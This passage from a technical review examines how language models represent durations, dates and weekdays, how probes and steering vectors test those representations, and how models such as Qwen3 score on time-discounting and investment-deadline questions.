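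Adding noise to the projected dimensions at the date token lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy, even when the noise covered only two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Tiblias and colleagues ran this test on dates, seasons and phases of the day, so it doesn't cover the logarithmic line for durations.

That result has other weaknesses. The stress scores of different shapes are often close, and the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate them. The durations in the prompts were spaced logarithmically, so equal steps on a logarithmic scale were also equal steps in the list. A model that had learned only the order of the phrases could therefore show the same pattern. On the duration questions, the four smaller instruction-tuned models were right at most 32 percent of the time, no better than picking one of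 the three names at random.

### Logarithms, and how much room a horizon gets

The time horizons in the prompts for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 range from one second to five centuries, or about ten orders of magnitude, so on a linear scale almost every deadline people deal with lies at the very bottom.

| Duration | Position on a linear scale | Position on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.10% | 71% |
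| 8 months | 0.13% | 72% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 83% |

A model with a linear time scale would need very high precision to distinguish 6 months from 8. A logarithmic scale spaces doublings equally, so the step from 6 to 8 months takes up about 40 times as large a share of the range as on a linear scale.

Human perception often follows a similar rule. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed fraction k of the starting value, ΔS = k · S. If every just-noticeable step has the same size on an internal scale, adding up the steps gives a position of (1/k) · log S. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 19 durations from one second to one year. At all 16 upper layers in both models, the distances between activations matched differences in log duration better than differences in seconds.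 A power law with a fitted exponent matched them better still at 9 of the 16 layers in Llama and 4 in Mistral, so the compression for durations isn't always fully logarithmic.

Studies in which linear probes recover raw values are compatible with a logarithmic representation, because a logarithm is almost straight over a short range. If values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, a linear readout of their logarithms recovers the raw values with an R² of 0.992. Between 1 and 10, the R² is still 0.93.

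The same models did no better than guessing when asked which of two durations was longer. Llama was right 47.9 percent of the time and Mistral 47.1 percent, probably because the activations depend heavily on the unit. Activations for different durations in the same unit were closer together than those for equal durations in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes". Much of the logarithmic pattern may therefore come from the order of the units, a shortcut that a probe for horizons could also use. The study planned a follow-up with all durations in one unit but didn't run it, so the models may be failing to convert units rather than to compare lengths.

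Llama did better on plain quantities, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". Its estimated threshold for telling two values apart was a difference of about 20 percent, with a margin of error from 4 to 36 percent. If that threshold also held for durations, the model would be able to tell 6 months from 8, which is a third longer, but would struggle to tell 9 years from 10, which is 11 percent longer. Its errors in the investment example would then cluster near the point where the right answer changes.

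Calendar years need a different kind of compression, because the logarithm of the year number hardly bends over a few centuries. Li and colleagues had twelve models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, and they compared the ratings with distances measured from the present. They fixed the reference year R at 2025. For two years i and j on the same side of it, the distance is

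|log|R − i| − log|R − j||,

and for years on opposite sides the two logarithms are added. For a future year, log|R − i| is the logarithm of the delay until that year, so this scale links dates to delays.

The reference distance fit best in six of the twelve models, including GPT-4o, where its R² was 0.54, compared with 0.45 for the plain logarithm and 0.40 for the number of changed digits. The plain logarithm or the changed digits fit better in four models, and in the two smallest Llama models no distance explained anything. When Li and colleagues replaced the word "year" with "number" in the prompt, the plain logarithm fit best in most models, which suggests that the word "year" makes the models treat the same digits as dates.

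Besides compressing distances, the formula adds a jump between past and future years. It places 2015 twice as far from 2035, which is 20 years away, as from 1925, which is 90 years away. A model that rated past and future years as dissimilar would match this part of the formula even without a logarithmic sense of time. Fitting past and future years separately would remove the jump. Li and colleagues did this for a set of neurons that respond more to years than to numbers. In one late layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76 percent of the variation in these neurons' activity across past years.

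### Where the shapes may come from

Language models might pick up these shapes from regularities in text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. For example, January and March appear together about as often as June and August.

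This symmetry is enough to produce a circle. With the months numbered j = 0 to 11, their co-occurrence rates form a table M whose entries depend only on the interval between two months. The waves cos(2πkj/12) and sin(2πkj/12) are eigenvectors of any such table, which means that multiplying them by the table only rescales them. If neighbouring months appear together most often and the rate falls smoothly with the interval, the strongest patterns after the constant one are the two waves with k = 1. A word embedding model summarises co-occurrence in a limited number of dimensions, so it keeps the strongest patterns. Each month then gets the coordinates cos(2πj/12) and sin(2πj/12), which lie on a circle.

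Years don't wrap around, so over a span from x = 0 to x = 1 the strongest patterns are roughly cos(πx) and cos(2πx). Plotted against each other, they form a U, the shape that several studies have found for the years of the twentieth century. A linear fit on cos(πx) alone predicts x with an R² of 0.986, the same as for the half circle. This account therefore predicts that a linear probe for years will succeed even though the underlying path bends.

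Karkada and colleagues report that the predictions match both word embeddings and large language models. The shapes also survive when the researchers remove every sentence in which two months appear together, if the embeddings have a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to a hidden variable that governs many of the co-occurrences at once. For months, this could be the time of year, because words like "snow" and "harvest" would still connect each month with its neighbours. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry, and its cases include the month circle and the circle of fifths in music.

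The same reasoning would give durations a logarithmic curve if how often two durations appear together depended on their ratio. "1 month" and "2 months" would then appear together as often, relative to their frequency, as "1 year" and "2 years". Counting how often durations appear together in a large body of text would test this. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* offers another explanation. Small numbers are much more common than large ones in web text, and a system with limited capacity does best if it gives common values more room. The study didn't retrain a model on different frequencies, so it can't show that frequency causes the compression.

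The present-centred pattern in years may also come from text. Li and colleagues found that their reference distance fits the similarities between years in Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with an R² of 0.64. This is indirect evidence about the text, though, because embedding models are themselves trained networks.

### Gaps and steps before any decision

The evidence so far suggests smooth curves, but some representations contain steps at the level of single words and numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between the activations for the numbers 4 to 20 in six models. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average of the other steps. A logarithmic scale can't explain this, because log(10/9) is 0.105 and the other steps in that range average 0.100. Cacioli found no such jump around 15, where the number of digits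 stays the same.

Adding a fixed extra distance for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary improved the match with the activations at every layer in the main analysis. The rank correlation rose by 0.02 to 0.09 at the boundary of 10 and by 0.16 to 0.48 at the boundary of 100. The larger gain at 100 may come partly from the method. The extra distance was 1 in both cases, but the numbers from 4 to 20 span 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, while those from 70 to 130 span only 0.6. The extra distance therefore dominates the prediction at 100. A control centred on 150 spans even less but gained at most 0.04, so the method is unlikely to produce the whole effect.

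The written form of the numbers seems to matter more than knowledge of categories. Temperatures showed no extra distance between cold and hot. Llama showed the effect even though its tokenizer encodes "9" and "10" as one token each, so the effect doesn't require a change in the number of tokens. The jump also appeared in the output of five of the six models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered at least 99.9 percent of the comparisons correctly, but the average gap between its logits for the two answers was 8.4 when the numbers were on opposite sides of a boundary and 7.8 when they were on the same side at a similar logarithmic distance.

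In the investment example, the right answer changes when the horizon reaches 10 years, which is also where the number gains a second digit. A model that compared the horizon with the delay could therefore switch at the same place as one that reacted to two-digit numbers. Moving the payout to 13 years would distinguish the two models. Writing the horizons in months would also help, because 9 and 10 years become 108 and 120 months, which both have three digits.

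Weekdays show a different kind of step. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts but did not draw that conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times.

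They also tested whether the position between two days affects the hour the model predicts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far off the circle, along the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely separately from the circle of weekdays.

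Moving an activation around the ring at a constant speed in layer 2 had little effect on later layers near each weekday but a large effect between weekdays. When a prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre of the ring along one day's spoke instead of around the ring towards the other day.

Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes when moving around the ring. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the layer where the intervention was made. Close to the output, a shift in the activation passes almost directly into the logits, while many later computations can amplify or suppress a shift in an early layer. In any experiment on collapse, the same model can therefore look graded or stepwise depending on where researchers intervene.

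Their result doesn't carry over directly to durations. There is little reason for a model to represent anything between Monday and Tuesday, whereas 7 months lies between 6 and 8. The logits for weekday names also account for part of the stepwise pattern in the output, though some of it remains when the researchers exclude those tokens. The theory of Modell and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because it allows isolated points as well as curves, and its formula concerns continuous paths, which don't exist between isolated points. Testing only a few horizons can also create gaps, which may partly explain the ordered horizon clusters at the end of the prompt in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

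Some discreteness can therefore be present in the representation before any decision. Researchers could test this for horizons by sampling them densely, for example every month from 1 to 40, and checking whether the distances between their representations jump from 9 to 10, at 12, at 24, or at the point where the right answer changes. Only a jump that moved with the payout date would suggest that the discreteness comes from the decision.

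### From a curve to a yes-or-no answer

A model can also make a binary decision using a representation shaped like a smooth curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to track the current line's length and work out whether the next word fits.

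The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running count as a position on a curved manifold. Families of sparse features divide this continuous curve into sections, with each feature covering only part of it, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular spots in its surroundings.

Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how much space remains. In a simplified version, the current count and the line width are angles θc and θw on the same circle. If a head rotates one of them by a fixed angle φ and takes the dot product with the other, the result is cos(θw − θc − φ). This is largest when the remaining space corresponds to φ, so several heads with different values of φ can cover the whole range.

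Finally, the model places its estimates of the remaining space r and the next word's length n along perpendicular directions, so a later layer can decide linearly whether the word fits. It can compute r − n and check whether the result is zero or more. If both estimates lay along the same direction, the activation would contain only their sum, and 8 characters of space with a 3-letter word would look the same as 3 characters of space with an 8-letter word.

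Choosing an investment by a deadline requires the same kind of comparison. The investment pays out in time if the horizon minus the delay, or the logarithm of the horizon minus the logarithm of the delay, is zero or more. A model that worked this way would give a yes-or-no answer while both durations stayed readable in its activations. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account of line breaking with interventions, but they also found character sequences that disrupt the count, so even a precise graded representation can lead to a wrong decision when irrelevant text interferes with it.

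## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A date can be easy to read from a model's activations and still seem to play no part in its answers. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" They trained a ridge regression probe on the activations at layer 1 to predict the sine and cosine that give a date's position on a yearly circle. The probe had an R² of 0.98 on held-out prompts. When they removed the probe's directions from the activations while the model answered, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, from 42 percent. Removing four other directions at the same layer reduced accuracy to zero.

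If U is a table whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1, removing them changes an activation h to

h − UᵀUh.

Removing k directions sets the coordinates along them to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. Removing four random directions lowered accuracy by 0.04 points on average. The pattern was the same in three other models. Removing four chosen directions cut accuracy from 44 to 0 percent in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51 to 0 in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 51 to 6 in Gemma 2 9B, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.2 points.

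The experiment supports Fadnavis and colleagues' conclusion that the model doesn't compute with the direction the probe reads. Whether we can also conclude that the model doesn't use the date itself depends on how they found the damaging directions and on what other information the activations contain.

### Searching for directions that matter

The search method is a variant of Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues designed to test hypotheses about what a network computes. In the usual version, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes, the search learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps k of the rotated coordinates between two runs:

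h(new) = h(base) + UᵀU · (h(source) − h(base)).

Suppose the base prompt asks for the number of days from 15 March to 22 June, and the source prompt asks the same question starting from 15 April. If the k coordinates encode the start date, the swap should change the base prompt's answer from 99 to 68. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains the directions on such pairs to bring the network's output after the swap as close as possible to the one the hypothesis predicts. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Training can't achieve a good score by breaking the model, because a broken model wouldn't answer 68.

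Fadnavis and colleagues call their method standard DAS, but they don't swap anything. They set the coordinates to zero and look for the directions whose removal does the most damage. (As printed, their objective would find the least damaging ones, since it minimises the model's loss on the right answer. But they report final values around −105, which this loss can't take, so they evidently flipped the sign.)

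A search for directions whose removal damages the model's answers can find directions that don't represent the date. Removing the four directions raised the loss by 69, whereas a model with no information about the two dates that guessed evenly among 365 durations would have a total loss of only ln 365, or about 5.9. After the removal, none of the model's answers began with a whole number, so the model had stopped giving durations rather than miscounted the days.

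The damaging directions also hold more of the activation, 19 percent of its length compared with 4 percent for four random directions and 3 percent for the probe's directions. Fadnavis and colleagues argue that a general disturbance can't explain the drop, because removing the random or probe directions also disturbs the activations and does no harm. But those disturbances are about a fifth as large. Removing the four directions in which the activations vary most caused a drop of 18.5 points, almost half of the full drop, even though those directions weren't chosen for the damage they do.

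The damage is fairly specific to the task. With the same directions removed, the model still answered all 80 addition questions and all 80 next-in-sequence questions correctly. Accuracy fell from 37.5 to 27.5 percent on subtraction questions ("after removing b from a") and from 17.5 to 8.5 percent on duration questions with a different wording. The subtraction result suggests that some of what the model lost is used for numbers in general. This would fit a finding by Goodfire, an interpretability company, that a single addition mechanism in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B handles sums, weekdays and months.

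It is less clear what the four directions represent. The model's word vectors closest to them are those for January, February and March. But the dictionary features that match them best at layer 1 respond to forms of "to be", which are part of the question's grammar.

### What an angle of 88 degrees means

Fadnavis and colleagues compare the probe's directions with the damaging ones by measuring an angle. For single directions of length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is their dot product. For two sets of k directions, U₁ and U₂, the singular values σᵢ of the table U₁U₂ᵀ are the cosines of k angles, and the average of these is

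θ = (1/k) · Σ arccos σᵢ.

The readout-mediator angle compares the set of directions the probe uses (the readout) with the set the model's answer depends on (the mediator). An angle of 0 degrees means the two sets span the same subspace, and 90 degrees means they have no direction in common.

For four directions, the angle between the probe and the damaging directions was 87.9 degrees, about what random directions would give. Random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular. The squared coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so in d dimensions each averages 1/d, and so does the squared cosine between two random directions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a typical cosine is 1/48 and a typical angle is 88.8 degrees. For sets of k directions, the approximation arccos √(k/d) gives 87.6 degrees when k is 4, and 100 random sets averaged 88.0 degrees.

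The probe and the model may still rely on the same information, even if they read it from different directions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that both equal the date, h = (z, z). A probe reads the first coordinate, and a later layer reads the second. The two directions are perpendicular, and the probe recovers the date perfectly. Deleting the first coordinate doesn't change the model's answer, even though that answer depends entirely on the date.

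Gemma's activations could hold such copies. When Fadnavis and colleagues averaged the activations by day of the year, the averages varied mainly along about 12 dimensions, so removing two or four of these still leaves most of the variation. The damaging directions match a circular code for the month with an R² of 0.88, which suggests that the date is also present in them.

Fadnavis and colleagues found no mutual information between the probe's reading and the "energy" in the damaging directions. But energy is a squared length, and on a circle cos²θ + sin²θ is 1, so the energy would be the same for every date even if the coordinates determined the date exactly. Their scan of the attention heads suggests that the model uses dates. In 24 heads, attention depends on the interval between two dates, mostly at 30 or 61 days, and removing the top ten heads together caused a drop of 17.2 points. Their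 second method for ranking heads adds only weak support, because the two rankings have a correlation of just 0.035.

One result is harder to explain by copies. LEACE, a method that blocks every linear readout of a chosen quantity, also left accuracy intact when used to erase the sine and cosine of the date's angle θ. But the activations for different months can still differ in faster waves, such as cos 2θ, or in a separate direction for each month. Such differences are enough for a model that looks up "March" and "June" individually.

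The same probe reached an R² of 0.956 on Pythia 1.4B before the model was trained, which supports this reading. An untrained network already gives each token its own random vector, so a regression can learn the right values for "March" and "15". In an early layer, the probe may recover little more than which words are in the prompt.

### Moving a year along a direction

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, changed the encoded quantity instead of deleting what a probe reads. They asked Llama 2 13B for six kinds of facts, including birth years, death years and populations, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They then used partial least squares, a regression that finds directions in which the activations vary together with a target, in this case the model's own answer, right or wrong. Seven directions predicted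 birth years with an R² of 0.91.

They then pushed the activations of 100 new people or places along each direction in 80 steps, covering the range seen in the training data. The table shows the answers for the philosopher Karl Popper along the fifth birth-year direction and for the German town of Zittau along the first population direction.

| Edit (share of the maximum) | Popper's birth year | Zittau's population |
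|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.4 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.6 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

The rank correlation between edit and answer is 0.98 in both cases, although only Popper's birth year changes in roughly even steps. The answer for Zittau's population jumps from that of a small town to that of a huge country and then to that of the world. A rank correlation can't distinguish the two patterns. If the answers took only two values and switched once in the middle of the range, the correlation would still be √(1 − 1/2²), or 0.87. With three equally long plateaus it would be 0.94. The other birth-year directions were less orderly. Along the first, Popper's birth year dropped to 1619 and then rose again to 1888 as the push grew, yet the correlation was still 0.91. The experiment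 shows that the direction controls the answer, mostly in the right order, but not that the answer changes in proportion to the edit.

Three differences between the designs could reconcile this with the result in Gemma. The first is that they use different kinds of direction. If c lists how each coordinate varies with the date and Σ describes how the coordinates vary with each other, ridge regression uses approximately Σ⁻¹c, while the first direction in partial least squares is proportional to c. Suppose one coordinate holds the date plus noise and another holds the same noise alone. Ridge regression subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction includes both coordinates even though a change of date affects only the first. Ridge regression also tends to produce directions along which activations vary little, and the probe's directions in Gemma hold even less of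 the activation than random ones do.

Removing a direction and adding to it also test different things. Removal tests whether the model needs the direction, which can be unnecessary if the model holds other copies of the date. Adding a large amount along the direction can outweigh those copies. The tasks differ too. A birth year is a single recalled value, while a duration depends on two dates and stays the same if both shift by the same amount.

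To separate these explanations, researchers could use both kinds of direction on the same task. In the duration question, they could change the probe's reading from 15 March to 15 April, leave the rest of the activation unchanged and check whether the answer moves from 99 towards 68. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) reports a partial version of this test, using dates that a model recalls. Moving activations along a curve fitted for time in Llama 2 7B influenced the release years the model gave for songs, films and books.

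### Steering the two Qwen3 models

Experiments on temporal preference also add directions to a model's activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using a steering vector derived from their probe, and scored how strongly the model favoured a long-term completion over a short-term one. The score was 0.17 without steering and 1.39 in the best result, at layer 22 with a strength of 50. They treat the score as log odds, so the rise of 1.22 multiplies the odds of the long-term completion by about 3.4. If the two completions share all the probability, the probability of the long-term one rises from 54 to 80 percent.

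In open-ended answers, steering with a negative multiplier made the model write about triage, and steering with a positive one made it write about strategy. The probe could be detecting these associations rather than time, so the change in wording doesn't show that the vector acts on time in particular.

At strength 60, output quality broke down. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that a straight push leaves the region where the curved representation is approximately a line. The push may also simply be too large. Adding a random vector of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. If that also ruined the output, curvature would not be needed to explain the breakdown.

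In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk computed a steering vector from the difference between Qwen3-32B's average activations on long-term and short-term answers. They added it at the last token of the prompt and at every generated token. On 100 held-out questions with explicit time words, the model chose the long-term option 77 percent of the time without steering. Steering at layer 44 changed this to 34 percent at a strength of −128 and 93 percent at +128. A random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the steering vector, never changed the share by more than 5.6 points.

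The more demanding test used money, which didn't appear in the task that produced the vector. The model had to choose between x dollars now and y dollars after a delay. The ratio m = y/x took eight values from 1 to 100, the delay took 12 values from an hour to ten years, and each combination came in eight sizes, which makes 768 prompts per condition. For each delay, Mráz and Shenk estimated the indifference multiplier, the ratio at which the model switches from taking the money now to waiting. If qᵢ is the share of "now" answers at the ratio mᵢ, the multiplier is

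m* = exp(Σ wᵢqᵢ),

where wᵢ is the width of the interval around log mᵢ, with boundaries halfway between neighbouring values. (The full formula also adds the logarithm of the smallest ratio, which is zero here.) For example, a model that always takes the money now up to a ratio of 2 and always waits from a ratio of 5 gets a multiplier of √(2 · 5), or 3.16.

| Steering at layer 40 | Average indifference multiplier | Share of "later" answers |
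|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The averages are geometric means over the 12 delays. At ten years, the negatively steered model took the money now at every ratio tested, so its multiplier was at least 100, more than 56 times the multiplier under positive steering. The multiplier under positive steering must therefore have been about 1.8, which corresponds to a return of 6 percent a year. A multiplier of 100 corresponds to 58 percent a year.

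The random control shows that the size of the push doesn't explain the effect. Across layers, the ratio between the average multipliers at −128 and +128 ranged from 4.55 to 14.46 for the steering vector and from 0.39 to 1.69 for random vectors. However, random vectors are a weak control because most of them have little to do with any choice. Comparing against a vector for caution or abstraction would be a stricter test.

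Steering also affected a task where the model isn't asked for a preference. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning multi-day trips, moderate long-term steering raised the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed, and short-term steering lowered it. At +128 the share fell again, probably because steering that strongly makes the text less coherent.

### Why the best layers for probing and steering differ

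In the 4B model, the probe is most accurate at layer 26, but steering works best at layers 19 to 22. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this a dissociation between probing and steering, and consider it consistent with the group of layers where they locate temporal preference. The gap is weak evidence for such a group, partly because the probe's accuracy at layers 17 and 26 differs by only a few test texts.

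A push of fixed strength also usually becomes smaller relative to the activations at later layers, because activations tend to grow with depth. This matters because layers in these models rescale their input to a standard size before using it, so the push's effect depends on its length relative to the activation. In Qwen3-32B, the average activation length rises from 202 at layer 24 to 355 at layer 48. If activations in the 4B model grow at the same rate relative to its depth, a fixed push loses about 4 percent of its relative size per layer. But at strength 50, the rise over the unsteered score falls by 20 percent in one layer, from 1.22 at layer 22 to 0.97 at layer 23. Relative size could therefore explain only a small part of the gap, unless activations grow much faster in the 4B model.

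A vector added early also has more layers left to act through. One added at layer 22 can still affect attention at layer 24, which stood out in patching experiments, but one added at layer 26 cannot. If this explanation is right, steering should generally work better below the layer where probing works best. The opposite was true in Qwen3-32B. The probe that uses the steering vector itself was most accurate on explicit questions at layer 24, the earliest that Mráz and Shenk tested. But steering changed choices on those questions most at layer 44, where the vector is smaller relative to the activation and has fewer layers left.

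No single layer is best for steering. The table's second column gives the largest difference in long-term choices between positive and negative steering. The third gives the average indifference multiplier at −128 divided by the average at +128, using the runs with randomly sampled answers.

| Layer | Explicit choices (points) | Money (ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 | 5.2 |
| 28 | 25.3 | 7.5 |
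| 32 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| 36 | 37.5 | 10.8 |
| 40 | 28.0 | 6.6 |
| 44 | 59.4 | 4.3 |
| 48 | 25.7 | 7.2 |

Layer 44 has the largest effect on the explicit choices and the smallest on the choices about money. The most effective layer therefore depends on the task as well as the vector, and comparing it with the best probing layer isn't enough to locate temporal preference. A fairer test would scale the push to the same share of the activation at every layer and use several tasks.

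### Graded control or a moved threshold

The curves for Qwen3-32B show that steering moves the indifference multiplier, which is a threshold, but they don't show that any single choice is graded. Suppose the model gives each prompt a score s and chooses "later" whenever s + βα is above zero, where α is the steering strength and β is the effect per unit. As α grows, the sum crosses zero for one prompt after another because their scores differ. The share of "later" answers then rises gradually, even though each answer flips only once.

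The 4B model's score gives a more direct view because it varies continuously. The table shows the score at the earliest and latest layers in the main results. Without steering, the score was 0.17.

| Strength | Earliest layer | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 1.13 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 1.30 | 0.87 |

Steering gives graded control over the score. At the latest layer, the score rises by about 0.014 per unit of steering strength across the whole range. At the earliest layer, the rise per unit falls from 0.028 to 0.023 as strength increases.

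A graded score doesn't require a graded representation of time, though. If later layers pass part of the added vector to the output unchanged, doubling the vector doubles its effect on the logits, whatever the vector represents. Both studies also built their vectors from examples labelled only as short-term or long-term.

In the choices about money, steering may change how steeply the model discounts the future, not just make it lean towards "later". If so, the shift in the multiplier should grow with the delay, whereas a constant lean might shift it by a similar factor at every delay. Mráz and Shenk found most of the movement at long delays. The median ratio between the multipliers under negative and positive steering was 4.90, but at ten years it was more than 56. A constant lean could also produce this pattern, because it moves the threshold further where the model's score depends less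 on the amounts, which may be the case at long delays. Recording the logit difference for every combination of amount and delay would show whether steering's effect on it changes with the delay.

Questions with more than two answers make partial shifts easier to see. For weekdays, Goodfire fitted one path through Llama's activations and another through its output probabilities, where each step moves probability from one day to the next. For time horizons, researchers could steer the model on the investment question while varying the stated deadline. A vector that lengthened the horizon the model represents should make it switch to the ten-year option at a stated deadline shorter than ten years, and stronger steering should make it switch at even shorter deadlines. A vector that only favoured long-term answers would raise the ten-year option's score by a similar amount at every deadline.

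## How graded the models' choices about time are

Steering experiments measure how far researchers can push a model's choices. Behavioural tests leave the activations alone and look at where the choices fall without a push. The usual measure is again the k of the hyperbolic curve. With the delay D in days, a reward A has a present value of

V = A / (1 + kD).

At k = 0.013, 100 dollars in 100 days is worth about 43 dollars now, and at k = 0.0025 it is worth 80. Even a consistent person gives a binary answer to each offer, and the gradation is in how the sum they demand grows with the delay. A test of gradation therefore has to find the sum at which the answer switches and check whether it grows with the delay as expected.

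### Two estimates of the same model's impatience

In 1999 Kris Kirby and colleagues published a questionnaire of 27 items, each offering a smaller sum today or a larger one later. An item is a fair trade for a person whose k equals

(later sum / earlier sum − 1) / D.

One item offers 31 dollars today or 85 dollars in a week, which are worth the same to someone with k = 0.249. Anyone who waits has a lower k, and anyone who takes the 31 dollars has a higher one. The score is the k that agrees with the most answers.

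Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but not to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model they used in their probing and steering experiments. The system prompt cast the model as either a 35-year-old with a stable job or a patient in treatment for heroin use, because Kirby and colleagues had compared such patients with people who didn't use drugs. The models answered with greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token.

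In a second test, they kept each item's earlier sum and delay fixed and tried later sums of up to 20 times the earlier sum to find where the answer changed. This gives a separate k for each item whose answer changed.

| Respondent | k from questionnaire | Consistent answers | Items with a switching point | Median k from search | Mean k from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
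| Qwen3-4B as patient | 0.0041 | 85% | 24 of 27 | 0.033 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-8B as patient | 0.0025 | 89% | 9 of 27 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% | | | |
| Human patients | 0.025 | 94% | | | |

On the questionnaire, the two models with the stable job discount five to eight times less steeply than the human controls, a result the paper's abstract reports. In the search, however, Qwen3-4B has a higher median k than the controls, and its mean k is 30 times the figure from the questionnaire. Its highest k for a single item is 0.657, which would make $100 in 100 days worth $1.50 today.

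The two methods can disagree because each answer on the questionnaire only places k above or below one value. Another item offers 47 dollars today or 50 dollars in 160 days, which are worth the same at k = 0.0004. A respondent with a k of 0.1 on both items and one with a k of 0.0025 on both would give the same answers, refusing to wait for the 50 dollars but waiting for the 85 dollars. The full set of items narrows k down only if the same k applies to all of them, and the search suggests that no single k does.

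The questionnaire also can't show that a respondent pays attention to the delay, because items with a higher fair k have a higher ratio between the two sums. Someone who ignored the delays and waited whenever the later sum was at least 15 percent larger would score a k of 0.0016, with all 27 answers consistent. Qwen3-8B got that score, as did the Claude and Gemini models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested. The search could expose such a rule, because it would produce a k of 0.021 for a one-week delay and 0.0009 for a 160-day delay. A plot of each item's switching ratio against its delay would show whether the models follow this rule, but the published results give only the mean, median and maximum across items.

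When the search finds no switching point for an item, Rios-Sialer and colleagues record extreme present bias, meaning that the model refuses to wait even for 20 times the money. For Qwen3-8B this can't be right in every case. The questionnaire has 27 items, three at each of nine levels of k, and 18 of them are fair at a k above 0.0016. A model with a score of 0.0016 should wait on those 18. Qwen3-8B got that score with 25 consistent answers, so it took the money today on at most 11 items. The search found no switching point on 19, so on at least eight of those the model had been willing to wait for the original sum. On those eight or more, either it waited whatever the sum was, or its answers didn't change with the sum consistently enough for the search to find a switching point.

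Rios-Sialer and colleagues also criticize the models because a change of one dollar can reverse their answer. This is weak evidence of incoherence, because under greedy decoding even a perfect hyperbolic discounter would switch at an exact dollar amount. The wide variation in k between items is better evidence, as are the answers the models give after reasoning in writing. When it reasoned first, Qwen3-4B switched on only 10 of the 27 items. It turned down 620 dollars in a week for 31 dollars today, on the grounds that money now is useful for immediate needs. In the role of the patient, it once wrote that it would prefer 14 dollars today and then answered "later".

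### Thirty models and nine deadlines

Discounting can show that a model's choices are inconsistent but not that they are wrong, because no value of k is wrong in itself. A deadline does make one of the answers wrong, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues built their larger test on this, using the same kind of investment question as in the 8-month example. The earlier option always pays 20,000 dollars in 6 months, and the later one pays 100,000, 300,000 or 500,000 dollars in 10 years. The prompt gives either one of nine time horizons, from 1 month to 50 years, or no horizon.

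Each combination appears with two styles of label (a/b or x/y), in both orders, and in eight framings, such as a household, a committee or a personal choice. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 960 prompts for each of 30 models, and all 28,800 replies contained a readable choice.

At horizons of 1 and 3 months, neither option pays in time, so no answer is coherent. At 1, 2 and 5 years, only the 6-month option pays in time, so a coherent model would never choose the long-term one. From 10 years on, both pay in time, and the long-term option pays at least five times as much. Taking the earlier money could still make sense, but only for someone able to reinvest it at more than 18 percent a year.

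The table shows results for four of the models. Each cell gives the percentage of long-term choices, followed by the order stability, also in percent. Claude Opus 4.7 comes from Anthropic and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI.

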